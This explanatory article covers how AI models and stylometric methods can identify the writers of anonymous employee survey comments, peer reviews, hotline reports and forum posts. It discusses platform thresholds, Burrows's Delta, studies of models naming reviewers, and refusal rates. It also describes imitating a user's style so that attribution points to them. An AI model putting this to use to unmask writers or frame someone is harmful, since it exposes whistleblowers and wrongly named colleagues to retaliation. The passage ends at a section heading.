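# Using AI to identify the authors of anonymous surveys, reviews and whistleblower reports

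## Anonymous answers, reviews and reports, and who might ask an AI to trace them

Authorship attribution means finding out who wrote a text. Historians do it with unsigned pamphlets and police with ransom notes. It becomes unmasking when someone names a writer who chose to stay anonymous. Much of what people write about their workplaces is anonymous by choice, including answers to employee surveys, reports to whistleblower hotlines, reviews of employers on public websites, and forum posts. Scientists also review each other's papers anonymously. Tracing such a text used to take a specialist, or a manager who knew her staff's writing well. Language models, the systems behind AI assistants, can now do part of the work on request, and some can name a writer from a single text.

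The operator is the organisation that puts an AI model into its own product or workflow and gives it standing instructions, such as an employer that runs an assistant inside its HR software. The user is the person who then works with the assistant, such as an HR analyst with a spreadsheet of comments, a manager who has just read that his team finds him evasive, or a compliance officer with an unsigned accusation of fraud. The absent writer is the person who wrote the anonymous text, who takes no part in the exchange and may never learn that it took place. The user can explain to the assistant why the name matters, but the absent writer can't explain anything. If the assistant names someone, that person bears the consequences, whether they are the absent writer or a colleague named by mistake.

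In an invented example, a company invites its staff to take a survey and tells them that their answers are anonymous. On one team of 12, several people write critical comments about how the team is run. The company has an HR assistant, built on an AI model, that can read the survey comments and the archive of the team's chat channel. The company has instructed it to match each critical comment to a name by comparing the comments with the 12 members' chat messages. The company is the operator, an HR analyst is the user, and the people who wrote the comments are the absent writers. The candidate pool, the set of people who could have written a given comment, is the team. Such a pool is closed because it certainly contains the writer.

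### Anonymous, confidential, pseudonymous

Microsoft, which sells an employee-survey product called Viva Glint, distinguishes between "anonymous" and "confidential", which people often use interchangeably. Answers to an anonymous survey can't be definitively linked to a person. In a confidential survey the link exists, but the organisation sees aggregated results and nobody discloses who the respondent was. Outside surveys, too, nobody is meant to know who wrote what in an anonymous channel, while in a confidential channel a few authorised people know but must not tell others. Pseudonymous writers use a stable name that isn't their legal one, so readers can recognise the same person across posts without knowing who it is.

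Whistleblower hotlines usually let reporters withhold their names. The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) from NAVEX, a company that runs reporting and case-management systems, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous, with a higher share on the web (71%) than by phone (50%). Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, puts the anonymous share of its cases at 56%. Anonymous reporters can return to the system later and add to their reports, so an investigator can question them without learning who they are. At NAVEX's median organisation, 31% returned to do so, up from 26% the year before.

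Organisations have a reason to want the names of anonymous reporters. In NAVEX's data, the median substantiation rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. It is unclear from these figures whether anonymous reporters are wrong more often or investigators run out of people to ask. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* describes an experiment in which anonymous whistleblowers seemed less credible than named ones when messages went in only one direction. The difference was no longer statistically detectable when the two sides could write back and forth.

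Peer review is confidential by these definitions, though nearly everyone calls it anonymous. Authors don't learn who reviewed their paper, but the editor who picked the reviewers knows, and fellow reviewers may know as well. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* randomly assigned papers and reviewers to two conditions. Reviewers of the same paper could see each other's names in one condition but not in the other.

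Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, publishes reviews without names and says it declines requests for reviewers' identities and resists subpoenas. The cryptocurrency company Kraken sued ten employees over negative reviews in 2019 and subpoenaed the site before the parties settled (Fortune, 2024). A court later ordered Glassdoor to identify former employees of the toy company Zuru, which wanted to sue them for defamation (Fortune, 2022). A subpoena is only useful if the site may hold identifying information, so Glassdoor's promise is closer to confidentiality than the word "anonymous" suggests. In 2024, amid complaints that the site had attached real names to users' accounts, Glassdoor's chief executive said that anonymous posts would "always stay anonymous" (Fortune, 2024).

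A forum typically has each user's email address and login records, while everyone else sees a username. Years of posts under one username give a stranger far more writing to compare than a survey comment does, and more personal details.

### What a survey platform stores

Most employee engagement surveys are confidential rather than anonymous, two consultants at the firm Mercer Sirota told SHRM, the American association of HR professionals. The main reason is that confidential surveys allow more analysis. According to *Anonymous Survey vs Confidential*, by the survey vendor Perceptyx, the employer's HR database supplies each respondent's email address, employee ID, department, role and length of service, and every employee gets an individual link. The employer can then compare departments, follow trends over several years and send reminders only to people who haven't answered. Perceptyx says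 a truly anonymous survey has to give all of this up. Everyone receives the same generic link, and the platform must also suppress metadata such as IP addresses, device identifiers and link parameters.

An employer can miss that standard without meaning to. Qualtrics, a large survey-software company, offers an "anonymous link" but says it records IP addresses by default. North Dakota State University's *Qualtrics* (2023) warns staff that responses are anonymised only if somebody turns on a separate setting. It adds that when this setting is on and the survey uses individual links, the survey's owner can still see which contacts have responded, but not which response is whose.

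That last arrangement makes it hard to judge the common suspicion that a survey isn't confidential. SHRM reports that an employee received an email saying she hadn't completed her survey yet, and that a *Forbes* columnist asked who would trust a survey's confidentiality after such a message. The email shows that somebody tracks participation, but not that anybody can connect her answers to her.

Platforms that do link answers to respondents differ in who can see the link. Quantum Workplace keeps the data itself and can trace answers, but says in *Is the Engagement Survey Confidential?* that it doesn't give the employer any respondent's identity. 15Five links engagement answers to employee accounts and shows only group results, but its exit and onboarding surveys have no minimum group size, and account administrators can read individual responses. According to Microsoft's *How Viva Glint helps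 you protect your privacy*, an employer using Viva Glint can let a small number of administrators export identifiable answers even from a confidential survey. If it does, respondents see a notice about this at the start of the survey.

In the example of the 12-person team, an analyst with such an export wouldn't need an AI to compare writing styles. Style matching becomes attractive when the record doesn't exist or the analyst isn't allowed to see it. In the second case, the analyst would be using the assistant to get around the platform's access controls.

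### Reporting thresholds, and why comments escape them

A reporting threshold is the minimum number of respondents a group must have before anyone sees its results. Gallup's *Are there times when I won't receive a report* gives a default of four. Workday's Peakon lets an employer go as low as three. Viva Glint defaults to five for scores and ten for comments, and an employer that goes below three can no longer classify the survey as confidential. When a team falls short, Glint includes its answers only in the results for the next level up, so four responses from one manager's team would appear only in the director's figures.

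A threshold alone doesn't stop a manager from working out one person's score by subtraction. Microsoft gives the example of a six-person team with five members in North America, who rate their manager "Very Good", and one in Europe, who chooses "Very Poor". With a threshold of five, the manager can't see a European score, but she could see the average for all six people and the average for the five in North America. If ratings run from 1 to 5, she could multiply each average by the number of people to get totals of 26 and 25, which would show that the European gave a 1. Glint therefore also withholds the North American score unless more than two respondents fall outside that subgroup.

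These rules protect numerical answers because a single number disappears into an average, but comments aren't averaged. Once enough people have answered, Glint shows managers every comment verbatim. Peakon also displays comments verbatim. The threshold counts respondents, not comments. Microsoft's *Manager Quick Guide* gives the example of a team that returns ten responses with only one comment, which the manager can see.

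Timing can further narrow down who could have written a comment. In an example Workday gives, the settings make comments visible once six people have answered over a longer window, even if only three of them answered in the current survey round. A comment from that round then has as few as three possible writers. Another setting controls whether each comment shows its own date or only the date the round closed.

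Microsoft says it sets a higher threshold for comments because a reader might notice a style peculiar to one person. Wojtek Kubik, who heads product management for employee experience at Qualtrics, told TechTarget that there were people on his own team he "could probably pick out from a mile away". He said that employers set thresholds of 30 to 50 people for written answers, several times Glint's default, and that Qualtrics was also testing the use of AI to rewrite comments.

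If ten of the 12 people on the invented team responded, Glint's default settings would let the manager read every critical comment word for word. The threshold would then guarantee only that each comment came from one of at least ten people, and the chat archive holds writing samples from the whole team.

### Does the promise make people more candid?

Survey vendors generally assume so. The evidence is patchier than their advice, and the strongest result concerns something more specific than a promise.

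Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, ran a field experiment with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed 2,245 workers at two plants by phone about threats and harassment by direct supervisors, and randomly varied how the survey protected respondents. When asked directly, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Other workers answered under a method called hard garbling, which automatically records a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker said. Nobody who sees a recorded complaint can tell whether the worker made it. With this method, reports of threats rose by 45%, of sexual harassment by 271% and of physical harassment by 290%.

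The researchers can still estimate how many workers meant to complain, because they know how much noise they added. If the survey turns a random share *g* of all answers into complaints, and a share *p* of workers meant to complain, then the recorded share of complaints is *y* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*p*, which gives *p* = (*y* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). For example, if *g* is 20% and *y* is 24%, the estimate of *p* is 5%.

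Boudreau and colleagues also surveyed some workers without collecting the names of their supervisor and production team, but this alone had no significant effect on reporting. Workers became much more willing to report when they could plausibly deny having made a complaint. Free-text answers don't give them that protection, since a worker can hardly claim that a paragraph in her own words was generated at random.

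In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) found no clear benefit from privacy. They mailed a questionnaire about sexual assault, childhood abuse, combat and mental health to 324 male American veterans of the Gulf War era. One group's questionnaires carried a visible identifying code. A second group used coded envelopes, which staff separated from the questionnaires on arrival. The third returned unmarked envelopes and sent a coded postcard separately, so nobody could link a man to his answers. Response rates were 56.0%, 63.3% and 62.3%, differences that could easily be due to chance. Paying $20 instead of $10 raised the rate from 52.8% to 68.1%. The share of respondents who disclosed sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3% and was highest in the second group. Fewer than 70 men answered in each group, so the estimates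 are rough. Murdoch and colleagues suspect that privacy conditions partly change who responds, not only how honestly people answer.

The difference in settings may explain the gap. The garment workers were accusing a supervisor who could punish them the next morning, while the veterans were describing their own pasts to researchers. A critical comment about a manager seems much closer to the garment workers' situation.

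In observational data, people's use of anonymity varies with what they are reporting. *What's the Inside Scoop?* (Sockin and Sojourner, 2020) found that Glassdoor users who supply negative information about an employer are more likely to conceal aspects of their identity. Concealing these details makes a review less useful to jobseekers, who rate negative reviews as more helpful than positive ones. Across all hotline reports in NAVEX's data, 43% of those about workplace civility were anonymous, compared with 7% of those about an imminent threat to people, animals or property.

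All of this depends on whether respondents believe they can be identified, whatever the platform stores. *The online survey in qualitative research* uses the term "felt anonymity" for the feeling that one can't be identified, when no technical measure guarantees it. Some respondents don't feel anonymous even when researchers offer them privacy. In *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, a comparison of interview formats, one survey participant knew several people at the university running the study, including the person the participant felt guiltiest about, and left out details for fear of being discovered.

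## Writing style, content and metadata as evidence of authorship

Suppose one of the critical comments from the invented 12-person team reads, "whilst the new rota looks fair on paper, nobody asked those of us who cover the Porto client." The style is one clue, because the writer skips the opening capital letter and uses "whilst" instead of "while". The content is another, because only some of the team cover the Porto client. Metadata may add a third if, for instance, the survey results show that the commenter joined less than two years ago.

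The clues are much stronger together. If four of the 12 joined in the past two years, and two of those four cover the Porto client, the analyst only has to use style to tell two people apart. One of them may write "whilst" in the team chat every day. But each step can also exclude the real writer. If HR recorded her start date wrongly, the analyst will compare the styles of two people who didn't write the comment, and one of them will still look like the better match.

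Language models can combine clues in a similar way. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, correctly named the writer of a review for the journal *Nature Sustainability*. The model's explanation cited the reviewer's remark about being mainly a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's reading of a debate about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. A model's explanation doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer, but a human expert might use the same clues.

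Desai and colleagues also tested how often a model could identify an author from a paper's topic alone. For 34 recent papers on language technology, they asked Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases when given five keywords, and in 53% when given the title and abstract. When they gave it the full text and asked who wrote it, it named one in 76%. The last increase isn't all due to style, because a full paper also has far more content than its abstract.

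Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its content, which helps to separate the two kinds of evidence. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise their authors' style. Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying authors then fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% on papers. An employee who has a chatbot rewrite her comment may remove a telltale word such as "whilst" but leave in a mention of Porto that could help identify her.

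Content helps less when all the candidates work on the same things. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors. The model's first choice was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 graduate researchers and 20% for random guessing. When the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, the model's shortlist averaged 1.8 names and included the true author in 84% of cases. With the most closely matched specialists, it averaged 2.8 names and included the author in 51% of cases, slightly below the 56% expected from a random shortlist of that length. Members of one team resemble the matched specialists, so a complaint about the rota hardly narrows the pool unless it includes a detail that only two of them would know.

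### Burrows's Delta

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, traditionally focuses more on very common words like "the", "of" and "but" than on striking ones like "whilst". *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that stylometry keeps these common words, whereas researchers who study a text's topic usually discard them. According to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts of the Apostles?* (2026), stylometry relies on them because they carry little meaning and authors use them unconsciously. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used common words to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written disputed essays in the *Federalist Papers*.

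John Burrows introduced a measure called Delta in 2002. It remains one of the most influential in the field, according to Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*. The analyst picks the most frequent words in a collection of texts (Burrows used 150) and works out what share of each text every word makes up. She then standardises each share:

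*z* = (*p* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *p* is the word's share of one text, *μ* is its average share across the collection, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the share varies from text to text. If "but" makes up 0.40% of words on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points, a text where it makes up 0.52% has a *z* of 1.2. Without this step, "the" would outweigh every other word because it is the most common.

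Delta is the mean absolute difference between the standardised values of two texts:

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ |*z*ᵢ(text 1) − *z*ᵢ(text 2)|

The sum runs over the *n* chosen words. With only three words and two candidates, the calculation might look like this:

| Word | Anonymous text | Candidate A | Difference from A | Candidate B | Difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
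| of | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| the | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Mean | | | 0.23 | | 1.13 |

A is much closer, so Delta points to A. It would point to A even if somebody else had written the text, because A would still be closer than B. This is a problem only when the pool is open rather than closed, meaning that it may not contain the writer. The analyst then also has to decide when even the best match is too distant.

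Burrows tested this on 32 long poems, half of them by poets outside his reference set. He correctly attributed 15 and correctly placed another 15 outside the set. Hoover's *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* (2004) reported less clear-cut results with samples of about 25,000 words from American novels. With the best settings, Delta attributed 19 of 20 novels to the right author. But some novels by authors in the reference set had higher Deltas than novels by outsiders, so Delta was better at suggesting the right author than at ruling out wrong ones. Accuracy improved sharply when Hoover dropped words that came mostly from a single text. Such words probably reflected that book's content more than its author's style.

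Most current attribution systems use machine learning instead, but Pronin and Kazartsev point out that analysts can still break a Delta score down word by word. In the table, "but" accounts for nearly half of the distance between the anonymous text and candidate B. Someone whose employer accused them because of a Delta score could at least check which words produced it.

### Learned authorship representations

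A learned authorship representation is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Nobody chooses the features in advance. During training, the network processes pairs of texts by the same author and pairs by different authors, and an algorithm adjusts it until texts by one author get similar numbers and texts by different authors get dissimilar ones. Leaving out a scaling constant, a typical training objective is to minimise

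loss = −ln [ *e*^*s*₊ / (*e*^*s*₊ + Σ *e*^*s*₋) ]

where *s*₊ is the similarity between a text and another by the same author, and each *s*₋ is its similarity to a text by someone else. With one wrong text in the comparison, the loss is 0.13 if the right text scores 2 and the wrong one 0. If the scores are the other way round, it is 2.13.

The trained network can then compare texts by people who weren't in the training data, so an employer wouldn't need to train one on its own staff. The main difficulty is that people tend to write about the same subjects repeatedly, so a network can reduce its loss by learning subjects instead of style. Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, countered this by training on 197,559 authors with two texts each, with each pair chosen to differ in topic as much as possible. This may not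 remove the problem entirely, since style and content are hard to disentangle and may not be fully separate, as Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) note in *STEB*, a benchmark for such representations.

STEB includes tests of finding other texts by the same author, where a score of 100 means the right text always ranks first and 50 means it always ranks second. Counts of function words scored 43, and the best learned representation scored 78. In a smaller test, Rivera Soto and colleagues compared that representation with GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model from 2025. The learned representation ranked the right author first in 83% of cases and GPT-5.2 did so in 59%, although GPT-5.2 used at least 750 times as much computation.

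### How a language model can attribute a text

A general-purpose model can identify who wrote a text by comparing it with writing samples, recognising the writer from memory, or searching for information about possible writers.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent, a language model with access to tools, that attributes news articles to their writers. The agent uses clues such as the date, topic and location to find candidates, then compares the article with each candidate's earlier work. When the model judged style by impression and had few samples, it kept concluding that the two articles differed. It did better when software first measured features such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation. The study used GPT-4.1, which several generations of models have since surpassed, so better results are probably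 possible today.

A model can recognize an author from memory, without writing samples or a list of candidates, because it learned that person's writing during training. This works mostly for people who have published a lot online, as Desai and colleagues found with peer reviewers and Reddit users. A model can also search for outside information that fits the text. Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave models web search and pools of candidates to match users across platforms. The same approach can threaten the anonymity of interviewees who mention distinctive details of their lives.

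Most members of the invented team have probably not published enough for a model to recognise them, so the HR assistant would have to compare the anonymous text with their chat messages.

### Attribution, verification and profiling

Attribution means working out which of several people wrote a text. Verification means checking whether one particular person wrote it, typically by accepting a match if two texts are similar enough. Profiling means inferring what sort of person wrote it, such as their age group or first language. If a manager suspects one employee of writing a comment about the rota, checking that suspicion is verification. An analyst who concludes that the writer is British and new to the company has only profiled them, though HR records could narrow that profile to a few names.

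In *AuthBench*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) tested 47 neural models on attribution and verification, using 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages. The best model at verification had an equal error rate of 7.6%, meaning that at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common, it rejected 7.6% of true matches and accepted 7.6% of false ones. At this rate, an analyst who checked one comment against all 12 members of a team would wrongly match it to an average of 0.8 of the 11 people who didn't write it. The rate within a team could well be higher, because Huang and colleagues compared texts regardless of language, and people who write in different languages should be easier to tell apart.

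### Text length, genre and the size of the pool

In AuthBench's attribution task, models had to find another text by the same author among 21,808 candidates. The best model placed one in its top five in 25.8% of cases. Huang and colleagues also broke the results down by text length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The best models reached 18.7% on texts of up to ten tokens, 22.0% on 11 to 100, 43.9% on 101 to 500, and 54.3% on longer texts. A survey comment of a sentence or two would usually have between 11 and 100 tokens.

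Short texts are difficult because a single word can greatly change the *z*-scores that Delta uses. If a 50-word comment contains "but" once, the word makes up 2% of the text, and its *z* is 16, using the average and standard deviation above. If the writer happens not to use it, *z* is −4. Over several thousand words, such chance differences mostly even out.

Authorship is also easier to identify in some genres than in others. In AuthBench, the best model reached 83.8% on research papers but only 11.9% on product reviews and 8.8% on media reviews. Topic probably explains part of this difference, because a simple comparison of letter sequences reached 61.3% on research papers. Huang and colleagues caution that genre, length and language overlap in their data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one factor.

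A difference in genre between the anonymous text and the samples causes a separate problem. The HR analyst would face it, since people write differently in a chat window and in a survey form. Agarwal and colleagues tested such cases with texts from tens of thousands of authors. One person had written both instructions for making a curtain tie-back and a news piece about earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. The other texts included someone else's instructions for making a rug, which were much closer in topic to the tie-back instructions than the news piece was. General search methods that match vocabulary or meaning placed the right text in their top eight in fewer than 1% of cases. The best specialised system did so in 48.3% of cases in a collection of long texts and 68.4% in one of medium-length texts. The collections differ in other ways too, so this doesn't mean that shorter texts are easier.

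Finally, a larger pool contains more people who happen to write alike. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), Narayanan and colleagues picked the right blogger from 100,000 candidates just over 20% of the time. Zhang and Zhang found that performance can fall quickly even in small pools. They scored their agent with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of names given that are right) with recall (the share of targets correctly named). With 500 earlier articles per journalist, the agent scored 0.827 when it looked for one journalist, 0.595 for three and 0.363 for ten. Ten is close to the size of the invented team, but half of the test articles came from people who weren't on the list, which can't happen in a closed pool.

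Rewriting the articles made it harder for the agent to identify their authors. Ordinary AI paraphrasing lowered one journalist's score from 0.827 to 0.762, and rewriting aimed at the features that had identified the author lowered it to 0.561.

When Zhang and Zhang gave the agent a database of journalists and their past articles but no names to look for, it ranked the right journalist first in 7.8% of cases and in the top three in 15.6%. Its initial list of 20 candidates included the true author 78.1% of the time with the database, and 1.2% of the time when it had to rely on web search and the model's own knowledge. An employer can skip this search because it already knows who the candidates are.

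## Recognising a reviewer or commenter from a single text

On the invented team, the HR analyst has chat messages from all 12 people who could have written a comment. Desai and colleagues tested how often models can name a writer from memory, without such messages to compare. They gave each model one text, with no web search, and asked who wrote it.

The prompt, which anyone could paste into a chat window, asked for the author's name or a Reddit username and told the model to give its best answer even if it was unsure. The model also had to list the features of the text that suggested who wrote it, explain how it weighed them, and state its confidence.

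Earlier attempts to break the anonymity of peer review mostly targeted papers' authors, whose reference lists are a strong clue. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which Hill and Provost identified authors 40–45% of the time from citations alone, and later systems that reached 73% by also using the text. Reviewers leave fewer such clues. Of the 1,559 published reviews that Desai and colleagues collected, only 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of those cases and in 17% of the rest.

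### The ICML 2020 reviews

The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major AI conference. The organisers never published the reviews or said who wrote them, so no model could have been trained on them with the names attached.

Hal Daumé III, one of the paper's authors, had access to the reviews because he had co-chaired the conference's programme. He had approval from the University of Maryland's ethics board to analyse them. He ran all the experiments himself, and his co-authors never saw the reviews. The AI providers received the text of each review but no names, email addresses or reviewer IDs. The paper reports only aggregate results, which protects the reviewers but prevents outsiders from rerunning the test.

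The table gives the share of texts whose writer each model named correctly, for the ICML reviews and for two sets of public texts.

| Model | Developer | ICML 2020 reviews | Published journal reviews | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 55.4% | 21.4% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.8% | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 37.7% | 16.9% | 10.0% |
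| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 22.3% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% | 5.7% | 5.3% |

A random pick from the list of all 3,342 ICML reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time, and the models didn't have the list. The scoring was slightly generous because it accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. If only exact matches count, Fable 5.2's result falls to 50.1%.

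A smaller test gave similar results. Six researchers, four of whom co-wrote the paper, contributed 398 of their own unpublished or unsigned reviews from 26 conferences and workshops. Fable 5.2 named the right person for 56% of them. It did better on ordinary reviews (68%) than on meta-reviews (31%), which summarise other people's reviews and are much shorter.

A model might identify reviewers simply by knowing who is likely to review a paper on a given topic. Desai and colleagues couldn't check this on the ICML reviews without amending their ethics protocol, so they checked it on 789 published reviews. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer in 2.0% of cases when it had only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and in 28.4% when it had the review itself. So most of the evidence is in the review, which includes the reviewer's expertise and opinions as well as their style. On the ICML reviews,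 Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and less often when it mentioned the review's layout.

### Journal reviews and Reddit comments

The published reviews came from 47 journals and appeared after 22 September 2026, so they were not in Fable 5.2's main training data, which ran up to June. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 78% of the reviews in the *Nature* family of journals, which tend to use prominent experts. Across all 47 journals the figure was 39%, even after the researchers removed reviews that an AI-text detector had labelled as AI-written.

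The Reddit set had 1,258 comments of at least 200 words each, from 32 forums. Fable 5.2's success depended heavily on how much the user had posted in the same forum over a year. It identified the user for 2% of comments by people with no posts there, 13% for those with 1 to 50, and 69% for those with more than 500. It succeeded on 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but 13% in one about anthropology. The most active users raise the overall success rate because they wrote more of the comments. Fable 5.2 identified 26% of users at least once.

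Reddit already shows a username above every comment, so a model that names the user reveals nothing new. The danger is that a model could link an unsigned text from elsewhere, such as a review of an employer, to a Reddit account. Someone would still have to find out whose account it is, perhaps by searching for details the user has mentioned. Desai and colleagues tested only comments from the forums where the users usually posted, which probably made the task easier. The ICML result suggests that models can also recognise a person across different kinds of writing, because they had presumably learned how most reviewers write from papers and other public texts rather than from signed reviews.

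### Why familiarity predicts success

Desai and colleagues found that a model's own rating of how familiar it is with a person helps predict whether it can identify them. In a separate question, they gave the model only a name or username and asked for a familiarity rating from 0 to 3, then averaged the answers from two attempts. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews written by people it rated 3, and for none of those written by people it rated 0.

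The likely reason is that the model has to recall a name, which it can do only if it has learned to connect that name with a way of writing or a set of interests. The more signed text by someone it saw in training, the stronger that connection should be. Outsiders can't check this directly because developers don't release their training data. Desai and colleagues instead used a public collection of training text and counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference. This count correlated at 0.31 with Fable 5.2's success at identifying the reviewer, compared with 0.13 for the reviewer's number of papers and 0.11 for citations. These correlations are modest but fit the explanation.

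Among Reddit accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 identified between 17% and 56% of those it rated familiar and at most 14% of the others, so familiarity isn't just a measure of activity. One model's familiarity ratings also predicted another's results. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer of 35.1% of published reviews by people Gemini 4 Argon rated familiar, and 4.5% of the rest. Perhaps both models were trained on much the same public writing.

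Longer reasoning helps most when a model is only slightly familiar with the writer. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, it identified who wrote about 90% of comments at every setting. For unfamiliar accounts, its accuracy was 0% at every setting except the highest, where it was 8%.

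People who have published little are therefore mostly safe from recognition, but the model may still name someone. In a sample of 500 published reviews, Fable 5.2 gave a name for 442 and was right about 134. The model often gives a different name if asked again. When Desai and colleagues ran the Reddit test five times, 63% of comments received a wrong answer every time, and only a third received the same answer in all five runs. The model's stated confidence helps separate correct guesses from wrong ones, but that doesn't settle how far an employer could rely on it.

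A model that recognises someone may also be able to imitate them. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a username and a forum and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written the comments. For accounts it knew and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the target 45% of the time. Someone could use this method to plant a comment that an AI would attribute to an innocent person, though the result doesn't show that a colleague would fall for the imitation.

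### Kelsey Piper's tests

The journalist Kelsey Piper had found something similar in April 2026. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, she describes giving unpublished texts to Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model. It named her from 125 words of a draft about a Ukrainian television series. It also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a university application essay she had written 15 years earlier. For a passage from a fantasy novel, it needed about 500 words. Other models sometimes guessed wrong. For the television draft, ChatGPT named the columnist Matthew Yglesias and Gemini named the blogger Scott Alexander.

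To keep the model from getting her name from her account, Piper turned off its memory and used a private mode. She then got the same result on a friend's computer and through an API, an interface that lets other software send text to a model. These precautions were sensible, since a reader of The Argument who repeated the test at first got the names of other writers, most of them on a list of favourite authors in his account settings. After he deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. Desai and colleagues saw a more direct leak in an early run, when Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, quoted the account holder's email address while attributing that person's own text, so they used APIs for nearly all their later tests.

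Well-known writers are also poor test subjects. The wrong guesses in Piper's tests were mostly established writers, which suggests that models tend to name people who have published a lot. A model that does this will sometimes be right when a well-known writer tests it on her own drafts, even if it can't tell her style from that of similar writers. Such luck is unlikely to explain Piper's results on such different texts, but her tests can't show how often the method would work on other people. People whose tests fail also have less reason to write about them.

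According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), its journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence than Piper's, because the model may have seen the book in training.

Piper also tried texts by friends who had published little under their real names, and the models couldn't identify the writers. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, Opus 4.7 named Piper and another member of the channel, both close friends of the writer. Piper thinks friends pick up each other's writing habits, but shared subjects could also explain the guesses. She doesn't say how many passages she tried. Still, the model seems to have recognised the group and then named the members it could identify.

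### How often models refuse

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models, but still on fewer than 2% of texts in the main tests. They named nobody for 6.9% and 6.0% of texts respectively, counting both refusals and answers such as "anonymous". Many of those answers were statements that there was too little evidence.

Refusals were much more common in Claude Code, where Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. Desai and colleagues then tried a shorter prompt on 500 of the comments, asking only which Reddit user had written each one. In Claude Code, Fable 5.2 refused 443 times and gave the right username 22 times. Through the API, it refused 77 times and gave the right username 157 times. The researchers had replaced Claude Code's standing instructions with their own, switched off its tools and removed the account's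 email address, so it is unclear why the difference was so large.

The model's most common reason for refusing was that it might name the wrong person. With the original prompt in Claude Code, it mentioned anonymity in about half of its refusals to identify peer reviewers, but in only 19 of 199 refusals to identify Reddit users.

HR software built on a model would normally use an API, so the lower refusal rates are more relevant to the invented company. But none of these tests involved an employer asking about its own staff, and a model might respond differently to that.

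### What AI rewriting hides

A writer can try to avoid recognition by asking an AI to rewrite the text. Desai and colleagues had Argon disguise each text's style in two separate rewrites. This worked best on the six researchers' own reviews, where Opus 5.5's and Argon's success rates at identifying the writer both fell from about 41% to about 15%. On published reviews, Argon's success rate fell from 23.5% to about 15%. The drops for stories and papers were small.

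Rewriting protects well-known writers least. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, and still attributed an average of 27.5 correctly after rewriting. Desai and colleagues didn't test rewriting on the ICML reviews or use Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote the rewritten texts. Since Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5 from the original comments, rewriting may offer less protection than these results suggest.

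Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 3.5% of published reviews that the detector labelled as AI-written, compared with 45.4% of those it labelled as human. This doesn't prove that having an AI write the whole text is safer, because the two groups of reviews came from different people, and reviewers who rely on AI may also be less well known. Deleting old posts doesn't help against existing models, which have already been trained on them.

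### An employee whose writing is in company chat

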